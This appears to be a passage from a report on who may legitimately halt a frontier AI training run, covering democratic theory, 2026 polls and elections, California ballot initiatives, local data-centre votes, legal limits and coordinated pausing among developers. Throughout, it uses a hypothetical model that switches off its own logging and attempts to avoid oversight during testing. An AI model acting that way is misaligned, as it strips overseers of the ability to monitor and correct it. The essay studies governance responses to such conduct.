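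Landemore is more optimistic. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that large, inclusive groups reason well because their members think differently and so make different mistakes. She draws on Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individual ones. The best tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place. Five engineers from one company might all search the model's code for the logging fault, while an accountant asks who gains if the test is wrong.

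The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the result's assumptions nearly guarantee its conclusion. One of them is that the group can recognise a better answer once somebody finds it, which is doubtful when members cannot tell whether a repair has worked. Landemore also argues that nobody knows in advance which kinds of knowledge a new political problem will need, so excluding people risks excluding the knowledge that turns out to matter. The novelty of AI strengthens this argument. It is a good reason to hear from many people, though it does not show that a majority of them will be right.

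### The competence objection

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, thinks voters in most electorates are wrong too often for the jury theorem to support majority decisions. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that voters have little reason to study the issues, because one vote almost never changes the result, and that their errors point in the same direction instead of cancelling out. He compares such voters to a jury that convicts without listening to the evidence. He considers it unjust to take away people's liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, through a decision that is incompetent or made in bad faith.

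The developer could use this argument against a public vote, since a halt would cost it a great deal and many voters would not know what a training run is. Brennan is willing to consider giving more votes to people who pass a knowledge test, or letting a council of informed people veto the public's decisions.

Estlund replies that any such test also selects for other things. People who pass may be richer or share some prejudice, and that could outweigh the benefit of their knowledge. A test on frontier AI would favour people who have worked for developers, many of whom own shares in them. Brennan proposes excluding nobody. A government could ask everyone what they want, what they know and who they are, and then estimate statistically what the same public would want if it were better informed. This deals with the bias in who passes, but somebody still has to write the questions and decide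 which answers are correct, and experts disagree about whether advanced AI can be controlled.

Brennan's principle also applies to a decision to continue. If the run endangers strangers, they have as much right as the developer to demand a competent decision made in good faith. The developer's board is probably competent, but it has billions of dollars at stake. The objection therefore gives the developer grounds to demand a better-informed body, but not to decide alone. It is also much stronger against a mass vote on whether a model failed a test than against one on how much danger to accept.

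### Experts for the facts, the public for the risk

That distinction suggests the division of work that Rose (2026) proposes in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, where the public defines values and priorities and experts work out the technical implementation. In the panel's formula, experts would estimate the probability that a run is dangerous, and the public would decide how much worse a missed danger is than a needless halt.

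Ter-Minassian, who favours a mixture of expert and public decision, sets out two reasons for leaving the scientific questions to experts. Popular belief does not make a scientific claim true, and a crisis may leave no time for consultation. Her example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when epidemiologists' judgement took precedence over public opinion on lockdowns. But although epidemiologists could estimate how many infections closing schools would prevent, their training did not equip them to decide how much schooling to give up for each one. Elected governments generally made that choice.

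The division works badly when experts disagree, as they do about AI. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. One expert's view can also be hard to apply to a particular training run. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

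Somebody then has to combine the experts' estimates. Suppose three experts put the chance that the run is dangerous at 0.1, 5 and 20 per cent, and the public thinks a missed danger is 15 times as bad as a needless halt, so that any chance above 6.25 per cent justifies stopping. The run would be halted if the decision used the mean estimate, 8.4 per cent, but would continue if it used the median, 5 per cent. The public has set the acceptable risk and the experts have given their estimates, but neither group has chosen between the mean and the median.

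Experts also make value choices before they give a number. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists could report probabilities and let other people decide what to accept. But scientists have to make the same kind of decision to reach a probability. Suppose the testers read 1,000 records of the model's behaviour and find three clear attempts to avoid oversight and twelve that might be innocent errors. The failure rate is 0.3 per cent if they count only the clear cases and 1.5 per cent if they count them all. A tester who fears missing a danger will tend to choose the higher figure.

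The testers can reduce the problem by publishing both figures and explaining the doubtful cases, so that others can see where they used judgement. Keeping the roles apart is harder when the two groups meet. Ter-Minassian reports that members of a French citizens' convention on climate sometimes felt that experts were steering them, particularly when the advice conflicted with the members' priorities.

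### Consensus and buy-in as conditions

The Statement on Superintelligence makes a similar division in its conditions for resuming development. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published it in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

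Both conditions have to hold, so the public could refuse a system that scientists considered safe, perhaps because people feared losing their jobs, and scientists could hold back a system that the public was eager to have. The statement does not specify who would certify either condition, which is understandable in a text of about thirty words written to attract people who agree on little else. A law would have to specify this.

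To find out whether scientists agree, a government could survey researchers or appoint a panel. A survey needs a list of who counts as a scientist, and many of the people who know most about frontier models work for frontier developers. Including them lets companies influence the result by hiring, but without them the consensus may come from people who have never examined the models. The government would also have to decide what share of scientists must agree for a consensus to be "broad". Scientists might find it hard to agree about the safety of a system that nobody has yet built, although evidence from weaker systems could help.

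Public buy-in might mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a series of polls, and these can give different results. "Strong" buy-in could mean a large majority or one whose members feel strongly. It is also unclear whose public would count, which is the boundary problem again.

Since the prohibition continues by default, leaving the certifiers unnamed favours people who never want it lifted. It could also help a government determined to end the prohibition, which could appoint a sympathetic panel, commission a favourable poll and announce that both conditions were satisfied. An independent certifier with published thresholds would make both outcomes less likely, though it would need a source of authority. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 is more definite about what would end its temporary pause on advanced AI. The pause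 would last until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

### What the 2026 polls measured

Three American polls from 2026 show how much the question matters. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June survey in which the institute made voters choose between pairs of policies. Common Dreams reported a September poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, on the Sanders-Casar proposal, and named no other sponsor. Inquire, a firm run by a Republican pollster, conducted the October poll in Iowa and Ohio. According to Stanciuc's *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (2026), Inquire's memo does not state who paid for the poll.

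| Poll | Sample of likely voters | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 nationally, from online panels | A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% for the ban, 17% for no regulation |
| The same poll | The same voters | The ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% for the ban, 66% for standards |
| Data for Progress, September | More than 1,300 nationally | Support or oppose temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
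| Inquire, October | 501 in Iowa and 504 in Ohio | Reasonable safety measures even if the US is not always first, or innovation first with fewer rules | 67% for safety measures in both states; 24% (Iowa) and 26% (Ohio) for innovation first |

In the June survey, respondents preferred a ban to no rules by a wide margin, but they preferred mandatory standards to a ban by a similarly wide margin. A government could therefore win a referendum on a ban by making no rules the only alternative, even if many of those who voted for the ban would have preferred something milder. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed with a similar-sounding restriction, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, yet only 21 per cent chose the ban over standards. The two questions describe different systems, but people also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding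 statement when they are offered no alternative.

As Common Dreams paraphrases it, the September question combined a temporary pause with a permanent prohibition and offered no milder option. Support was 68 per cent overall and 63 per cent among Republicans, which is impressive for a proposal from two progressives. But the poll cannot show how many supporters wanted both the pause and the prohibition, or how many would have chosen mandatory standards instead. The October poll measured support for "reasonable" measures, which few people would admit to opposing, and did not include a question about a pause. In that poll, 85 per cent in Iowa and 87 per cent in Ohio supported government safety testing before release, which would amount to a halt only for a model that failed.

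Other polls measured a more general unease. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which half of voters said the same. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want it slowed and still oppose a halt.

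A poll can reveal more about public opinion than a vote can. The June survey offered the same people different pairs of options, which showed that standards were more popular than either extreme. Pollsters can also ask how strongly people feel, compare groups and repeat the question a month later. A referendum counts the yes votes but doesn't record whether those voters fear extinction or dislike the company.

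Unlike poll respondents, voters know that their answer may take effect, and they usually have weeks to hear the case against it. Officials publish the wording in advance, and every eligible person can take part, not just those a pollster reaches. Someone answering an online survey may never have thought about training runs before. Pollsters can narrow the gap by letting respondents hear both sides first. The University of Maryland did this in a survey about lethal autonomous weapons, and 74 per cent still favoured working for a treaty to ban them. A similar survey on halting frontier developers would be better evidence than most polls on a pause, although it would not give anyone legal authority to impose one.

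### Reading the midterms

In the November 2026 midterm elections, Texas voters replaced their governor with a Democrat who had promised to stop data-centre construction, and local ballot measures went heavily against the industry. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who campaigns for an indefinite international moratorium, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that voters were objecting to more than electricity bills and want a pause on AI development itself. He also cites polls in which Americans across the political spectrum favour a pause.

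The day after the election, Hashim (2026) concluded in the newsletter Transformer that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Polling before the election supports him. In a New York Times and Siena poll, fewer than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan put AI at the bottom of the list of what drove votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

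Yet Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The figures are compatible because a voter can name several major factors but only one most important issue. Someone worried about prices might blame data centres for expensive electricity and still answer "the economy". Before the election, Hashim and colleagues had similarly written that AI fed into wider concerns about corruption, jobs and bills.

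Even the 56 per cent figure does not show support for a pause, since voters can oppose a local data centre without opposing AI development. Krueger has some evidence that their worries went further. Mills reports that people in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" and that some wondered whether the centres would expand surveillance. But in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative was data centres with AI safeguards, apparently because many opponents objected to the lack of rules. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, though this may be because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres.

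Hashim's account of the election is therefore better supported than Krueger's. The strongest evidence for Krueger's claim comes from polls about a pause, and their results are sensitive to wording. Hashim still expects the election result to make strong AI legislation much more likely. If the new Congress passed a pause and the president signed it, the argument from equal say would support obeying it, even if few voters had a pause in mind. But the election would be poor evidence that the pause was wise, since hardly any voters had been asked to judge it.

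## Ballot measures and referendums

No American electorate has voted on whether to halt a frontier developer. The closest attempts came in 2026, when a Californian proposed two state commissions with power to restrain developers and voters in ten states decided whether companies could build data centres. Most of these were initiatives, in which citizens draft a law and put it to voters. A referendum is closer to a veto because it lets voters overturn a measure that lawmakers have passed, according to the government-relations firm MultiState. Some ballot questions are only advisory and leave the decision to officials.

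### How an initiative becomes law in California

California adopted the initiative in 1911. A proponent sends the full text of a proposed law to the Attorney General, who writes the title and summary that must appear on every petition. The proponent therefore does not control the wording that people see when they sign. One of the 2026 proposals was named the California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act. The California Attorney General titled it *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), which does not mention workers.

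The proponent then has six months to collect signatures from 546,651 registered voters, equal to 5 per cent of the votes cast in the last election for governor. If enough signatures are valid, the measure goes on the ballot, where it needs a simple majority to pass. The governor cannot veto it.

Most initiatives proposed in California never reach the ballot. Of the 2,152 submitted for a title since 1911, 19 per cent reached it, according to *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025). Voters passed 35 per cent of the 401 that did, so about one submitted initiative in fifteen has become law. Money is one obstacle. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* puts the average cost of an initiative campaign in 2024 at nearly $8.5 million, or $15.08 for each signature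 required.

California's legislature needs voters' approval to amend a successful initiative unless the initiative allows lawmakers to amend it themselves. OpenAI filed a measure on chatbots and children in December 2025 that would have let two thirds of the legislature amend it, while a rival measure from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media required only a majority. Proposition 22, which ride-hailing companies spent about $200 million to pass in 2020, requires seven eighths. A high threshold would help protect a halt from lobbying after the election, but it would also make it harder to correct mistakes or update a definition based on computing power, which could be out of date within a year or two.

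The process is also slow. The two commission proposals were filed on 1 December 2025 and meant for the ballot of 3 November 2026, eleven months later. In the hypothetical case of the panel of five, the training run has two months left, so California's voters could not decide on it in time. They could, however, have created a body beforehand with the power to do so.

### Two commissions that never reached the ballot

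Alexander Oldham, a resident of Point Richmond, filed both proposals. The first, #25-0033, would have created a Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission, with seven appointed members, within the state's Department of Justice. The measure would have applied to large developers organised as nonprofits or as public benefit corporations, which commit to a public purpose alongside profit. Each developer would have had to submit a plan for keeping that commitment, and the commission could have approved or rejected the plan. According to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*, a company would also have needed approval before substantially expanding its systems' capabilities.

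The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026), a review by the state's fiscal analysts, describes fines that would have started at 5 per cent of a company's annual gross revenue and could have reached 100 per cent if it did not correct the violation. Wilful offences, such as expanding capabilities without authorisation, could have brought up to five years in prison. But the measure would not have applied to a developer organised as an ordinary company. That limit makes sense for a law meant to hold companies to their promises, but it is odd for a safety rule, because a model that switches off its own logging is equally dangerous whether or not its owner promised to benefit humanity.

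The second proposal, #25-0034, came closer to a general power over frontier developers. It would have created an independent AI Safety Commission, again with seven members. The governor would have appointed three, subject to confirmation by the state senate. The attorney general would have appointed two, and the senate's rules committee and the speaker of the assembly one each. Commissioners would have served six-year terms and been removable only for cause. *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) would have barred anyone who worked for a frontier developer or had held a senior post at one in the previous three years. The panel of five, by contrast, gives two of its seats to companies.

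Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* describes the commission's main power as issuing "capability licenses". The amended text of January 2026 calls this certification, and it gives the commission much less control than a licence might suggest. A certified company could expand its models' capabilities after fourteen days' notice. An uncertified company had to give forty-five days' notice, and the commission could delay it for up to 180 days, but only after finding all of the following:

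- The company's plan for preventing harm was materially inadequate.
- A certified company of comparable scale had shown that better practices were feasible.
- The deficiency created a material risk of harm.
- Without a delay, the company would get ahead of certified competitors with better protections.

The text forbade the commission to delay the whole industry, so it could not have delayed a developer for failing to solve a problem that no developer had solved. Voters would have given the commission legal authority that the developers could not cancel, but its safety standard would have been whatever the most careful developer was already doing. That standard would have brought a less careful developer up to the level of its rivals, but it would have done nothing about a danger they all shared, which is the case that worries most people who want a halt. If the commission missed a deadline,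 the expansion could go ahead.

As an exception, the commission could issue an emergency order at once on substantial evidence of imminent catastrophe, imminent loss of human control or "active circumvention of required safety controls". A model that disabled its own logging might well qualify. The order would lapse after fourteen days unless the commission held a hearing and issued written findings, in which case it could extend the order by up to sixty days. So the commission could have interrupted the run in the panel's case, but could not have kept it stopped under that order if the repair took six months.

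The state cleared both measures for signature gathering in early February 2026. Officials' recommended date for petitions needing a full check had already passed, and the date for those they could check by random sample, 17 April, was ten weeks away. Meeting the April date would have taken about 7,600 valid signatures a day for each measure. Oldham withdrew both on 26 February, so voters never decided on either.

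Developers can also use ballot measures. CalMatters (2026) reported that critics called OpenAI's chatbot measure manipulative and thought the company had designed it to thwart stronger protections for children. OpenAI and Common Sense Media later merged their proposals, each of which had contained a clause to void competing AI measures if it won more votes. A developer facing a popular measure to halt its work could therefore propose a milder one with a similar name and a clause that would void the halt if the milder measure won more votes.

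### What the data-centre votes decided

On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026, The Next Web). Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Mother Jones report that voters in every place but one either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. That is an overstatement, because nine of the 40 results were non-binding, according to the breakdown in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026, Ballotpedia).

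| What the measure would do | Number | Outcome | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban data centres entirely | 5 | Passed | Yes |
| Ban some of them, usually the large ones | 12 | Passed | Yes |
| Suspend development for six months | 3 | Passed | Yes |
| Add zoning rules, a public vote or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed | Yes |
| Rezone land, permit data centres or uphold terms for one | 6 | Failed | Yes |
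| Advise officials for or against data centres | 9 | Went against data centres | No |

All seven Illinois votes were advisory. In Joliet, nearly 80 per cent of voters opposed letting the council approve AI data centres, but the council may still approve one.

Many of the partial bans apply to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio cities that adopted this limit: Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury. The limit allows an ordinary computing facility but not one on the scale that developers now want. Meta's planned data centre in Piqua, another Ohio city, would draw up to 1,400 megawatts. Piqua's voters approved a ban and recalled their mayor and two commissioners for backing the project.

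The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which rejected a proposal for independent technical reviews and public hearings on large developments by 325 votes to 105. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, points out that the proposal would not have affected the data centre already under way there, and the mayor objected to treating the result as a simple verdict on data centres. Clarksville, Arkansas, became a second exception on 1 December, when voters approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction, according to Platt (2026) in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. The vote was on financing, and McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, notes that it did not directly decide whether the project would go ahead.

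The wording of the measures is unlikely to explain the results. Klaus and colleagues observe that Californians who are unsure about an initiative tend to vote no. But *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's tracker, records that a yes vote would limit data centres in 28 of the November measures and favour them in the other 13. Opponents of data centres won 27 of the 28 and all 13, so voters were willing to vote yes when that would limit construction.

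### Stopping a building and stopping a developer

A town that bans data centres does not order any company to stop training a model. The developer can build elsewhere, rent computing power or use its existing sites. The ban also applies whether or not the developer's models have passed safety tests, and it does not stop a dangerous training run already under way in another state.

If enough places refuse, the combined effect could still be large. *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026) reported that nearly two thirds of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States in 2028 could face delays. Much of it is in Texas, where the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, promised a moratorium on construction. Such delays would be a form of pacing, since developers would have less computing power than planned. They would take effect late, because most sites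 due in 2027 are already under construction, and they would favour companies that already have capacity over those that need to build it.

The restart conditions also differ. Hinojosa's moratorium would end when Texas passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Under either the moratorium or those laws, a developer's permission to build would not depend on whether its models were safe, and the local votes do not authorise anyone to judge a training run.

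### Austria's finished power station

A vote in Austria was a closer example of a halt. By 1978 the owners of Zwentendorf, a nuclear power station on the Danube, had finished the plant and wanted to start it. In June, parliament passed a law permitting this, but it would take effect only if a majority approved it in a national referendum. On 5 November, 50.5 per cent voted against and 49.5 per cent in favour, a margin of about 29,500 votes out of nearly 3.2 million.

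The Zwentendorf plant never operated, although the voters had only prevented one law from coming into force. Parliament passed a wider ban that December, prohibiting the construction of nuclear fission plants for energy supply and the operation of existing ones. The owners kept Zwentendorf ready for several years in case politicians changed their minds, and gave up in 1985. Austria added the ban to its constitution in 1999.

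It is difficult to say how many people in Austria's 1978 referendum on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant were voting about nuclear power. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky supported the plant and had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. He stayed in office, and his party increased its majority the following year. The result was narrow and voters' motives were mixed, so it is weak evidence that the plant was unsafe. The vote was still binding, because the constitution had specified beforehand what a majority could do, and the government accepted it.

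Austria's vote on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant shows that a country can refuse to switch on something expensive after it has been built. But the plant could not be moved abroad, whereas a frontier developer could copy a finished model to another country in hours. A similar vote on a model would therefore need controls on its weights before the campaign began. Austria also went on importing electricity, some of it from nuclear plants in neighbouring countries. Its voters could decide which risks to host on their own territory, but they had no control over the reactors across the border.

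### Power the people kept

American courts have considered whether a public vote on one company's project is a proper use of public power. Eastlake, a suburb of Cleveland, amended its charter so that any land-use change approved by the council also needed 55 per cent of the vote in a referendum. Forest City Enterprises, a property company, wanted to build a high-rise apartment block on land zoned for light industry. The council approved the change, but voters rejected it. Ohio's supreme court sided with the company, ruling that the city had delegated legislative power to the voters without giving them any standard to apply.

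In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), the US Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. A legislature that delegates power to an agency has to provide standards because the power is not its own to give away. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that "all power derives from the people", who may keep some of it when they set up a legislature. Ohio's constitution had reserved the referendum to the people of each municipality, so Eastlake's voters were not using delegated power and the requirement for standards did not apply.

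This gives a public vote a firmer legal basis than a panel or a consortium, both of which need someone else to give them authority. It also supports two of the November 2026 measures, in Grove City, Ohio, and Janesville, Wisconsin, which require a public vote on certain large developments. It is a less complete answer to the procedural regress, because the Court took for granted that the people of Eastlake were the right people to decide, and Ohio law had set the city's boundary.

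Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. He thought that changing the rules for a single plot was more like deciding a case than making a law, and that the owner was entitled to a fair procedure, which a mass vote could not provide. His objection applies fairly well to votes on halting a developer. A vote to require all developers to stop if they fail a published test would make a rule, but a vote on whether a particular developer failed would be closer to a trial, and most voters would have seen only the advertisements. California's courts similarly allow initiatives on legislative matters but not on administrative ones.

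Voters also have only the powers that their constitution or charter reserves to them. In March 2026, opponents of a data centre in Independence, Missouri, tried to force a vote on its tax incentives, and a judge ruled that the ordinance was not open to referendum. Officials can sometimes avoid a vote by repealing the challenged ordinance. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, the council in Mason, Michigan, repealed an ordinance on data centres when residents petitioned against it, and the mayor said the council could re-enact it at the next meeting.

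### Limits on a state vote

Even an overwhelming vote in California would produce only a state law, and a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to begin legal challenges to state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but an act of Congress could.

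Whether a state's halt survives in court may depend on the reason the state gives for it. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Federal law reserved radiation safety to the national government, but the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because California had justified it on economic grounds, arguing that without a disposal method plants might become unreliable and expensive. If Congress took over the regulation of model safety, a state might similarly defend limits on data centres by pointing to electricity prices. It would have much more trouble defending an order to stop a training run on the grounds that the model was dangerous.

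The Constitution also limits state laws that burden commerce between states. In the leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a 2018 California initiative that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, wherever they were raised. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from outside the state, but the Court upheld the measure partly because it treated producers inside and outside the state alike. A rule about which models companies may offer to Californians could rely on that case. A California ban on Texans training a model in Texas for customers outside California would be far more vulnerable. Oldham's proposal reduced this risk by excluding activity with no material connection to California. It covered only companies with their main research operation or at least 100 frontier AI staff in the state, so a developer could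 have avoided the measure by moving enough of its operations out of California.

Neither Congress nor a state may pass a bill of attainder, a law that singles out a person or group for punishment without a trial. An initiative that ordered Anthropic by name to stop training would invite a challenge on this ground, but the challenge would succeed only if the order counted as punishment. Courts look at whether the burden resembles traditional punishments, whether it serves a legitimate purpose other than punishment, and whether the law's makers intended to punish. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a statute that banned government use of software from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company it named, because the aim was to protect federal computers. In 2002 another federal appeals court struck down a New York law that stopped one utility, Consolidated Edison, from passing on to its customers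 the costs of a shutdown at its nuclear plant. The Supreme Court has never settled whether the prohibition on bills of attainder protects companies.

A temporary halt to repair a fault looks more like the Kaspersky ban than a punishment. A permanent halt would be harder to defend if it followed a campaign that promised to punish the company. Drafters can avoid most of this danger by writing a general rule, but a rule that is general in form may still target one company. For example, another California proposal for 2026 would have let a new board reverse conversions of research charities into for-profit companies dating back to the start of 2024. One of its two sponsors was the mother of a former OpenAI employee who had died, and most readers could have guessed that the measure was aimed at OpenAI.

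### A national advisory referendum

A national vote would avoid the limits on state power, but the US Constitution does not provide for a national referendum that makes law. In *A National Advisory Referendum on AI?* (2024), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, instead proposed a vote that would inform Congress without binding it. He argued that Congress had held hearings and drafted dozens of bills but could not decide what it wanted. He would let people vote by post or online, mostly on questions about daily life, such as work and personal data.

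He argues that Congress may legally take steps that help it use its other powers, including the power to regulate interstate commerce, and that asking the public for guidance would help. Members of Congress have considered the idea before. They debated a public vote on joining the League of Nations after the First World War, and in 1964 a representative proposed an annual national opinion poll.

Frazier gives several reasons for going beyond ordinary polls to a formal vote. He argues that no single state should set AI policy for the country, as he thinks California did with privacy. A vote would also give companies and campaigners a reason to explain AI, which only a third of Americans had heard a lot about at the time. Finally, the many existing polls had not led Congress to act. This last reason is the strongest, but it may support his case less than he wants, because legislatures can also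 ignore advisory votes, as Joliet's council is free to do.

Legislators can also give advisory votes too much weight. Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union was legally advisory, but Parliament treated the result as an instruction even though most of its members had wanted to remain. A national vote to "pause AI" could put Congress under similar pressure without specifying which systems to pause, how long to pause them, or what should end the pause.

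Whoever writes the question can strongly influence the result, as the polls on bans and safety standards showed. Under Frazier's plan, Congress would write it, even though its members cannot agree on what they want. He suggests taking topics from a Senate working group's list, which would help with the choice of topics but not the wording. Governments can also use a consultation to justify a decision they have already made. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) cites Hungary's Voks 2025, a non-binding vote on Ukraine's accession to the European Union. The government organised it within weeks and used it to support its existing opposition to accession. Offering voters several options, including a milder restriction, would make it harder for a government to get the answer it wants.

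Money matters in any campaign, and the companies with the most to lose from these votes are among the richest in the world. California's Proposition 40, a tax on billionaires, appeared headed for defeat in November 2026 after technology leaders and prominent Democrats opposed it, although spending may not have been the reason. The local votes on data centers are evidence that money matters less. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) reports that 31 of 38 measures came from citizens' petitions, and residents won against an industry that could have outspent them many times over. However, a town of 20,000 is much easier to reach on foot than a state with 23 million voters. Campaigners for restrictions may also need rich backers. The group behind the measure on research charities published an open letter asking for support from Elon Musk and Mark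 Zuckerberg, who both run companies that compete with OpenAI.

Altman mainly worries that AI will make such campaigns cheap to run and hard to trust. A language model can draft a legally sound initiative, identify the voters most likely to sign and write a different argument for each of them, while thousands of invented people appear to agree. Much of this is prediction, illustrated by an imaginary vote in 2029, and he doesn't show that AI has yet decided a referendum. Cheaper drafting would also help groups that can't afford lawyers. But in a vote on halting a developer, many people would probably ask a chatbot to explain the measure, and the chatbot might belong to the company they were voting on, so even a fair answer would be open to suspicion.

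He recommends labels on AI-made political content, penalties for fake grassroots campaigns, and a compulsory debate period between an initiative qualifying and the vote. The debate period would probably do the most good, because exposing false claims takes time. It would also add weeks or months to a process that already takes most of a year.

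## Agreements among developers to pause together

A California ballot initiative takes most of a year and reaches only companies under the state's jurisdiction. A few developers could agree within days to stop training, wherever they are based, because each already has the legal right to stop its own work. It is less clear why they would need an agreement to do so.

### Why a developer will not stop alone

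Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out Anthropic's position in *When AI builds itself*, which the Anthropic Institute published in June 2026. They acknowledged that a single company could pause at once, but wrote that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause because another company would take the lead. They added that everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up in the meantime.

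Axios compared the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one of two developers.

| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| This developer pauses | 3 | 0 |
| This developer continues | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, this developer gets 1 more by continuing than by pausing. The same is true for the rival, so both continue and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by pausing. A promise to pause doesn't help by itself, since each would break it. A penalty *F* for breaking the promise works only if *d* × *F* is more than 1, where *d* is the chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in four, the penalty has to be more than 4, which is the most a developer can get in the table.

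Favaro and Clark, however, wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. A company with the payoffs in the table would continue while its rivals paused. Their statement makes sense if the payoff for continuing alone is only 2, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it builds. With one rival, the developer should then pause if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to pause too. With five rivals that decide independently, any one of which could spoil the pause, it has to be about 87 per cent sure that each will pause.

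A developer like that mainly needs a way to verify that the others have stopped. A developer with the payoffs in the table also needs to fear a penalty for defecting. An agreement has to work for both, because nobody can be sure which kind a competitor is. Favaro and Clark themselves called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", and noted that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

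Their argument applies only to dangers that come from the race between developers. In the panel's case, the developer's model switches off its own logging, and stopping the run reduces that danger whatever rivals do. A developer can reasonably ask its rivals to pause too before it gives up its lead out of general caution, but it has much less excuse to wait for them when its own model has failed a test.

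### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett worked out a joint scheme in 2023, while at the Centre for the Governance of AI. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
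3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds safeguards, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. The developers resume once they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the test that triggered the pause.

The third step changes the incentives on a body like the panel of five. The rival's employee stood to gain from a halt that affected only one company, but would lose most of that gain if the rival also had to stop its similar models. Some incentive might remain, because a developer that had fallen behind could use the pause to catch up, and a leader could trigger one dishonestly to hold back its competitors. Alaga and Schuett would rely on transparent testing and whistleblowers to prevent this.

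The proposal doesn't define what makes two models "similar" or how badly a model must do to fail. Similarity could mean architecture, size, training data or computing power, and the choice determines which companies have to stop. These gaps are understandable in a first proposal, but a company could agree to the whole scheme and then dispute every case.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to start and end the pause.

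| Version | Who triggers the pause | Whom it binds | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer, under public pressure after a failed test | Nobody | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The developer whose model fails an outside test, by notifying the others | Developers that signed the contract | The signatories together |
| Mutual auditor | A single auditor that tests every member's models | Developers that hired the auditor | The auditor |
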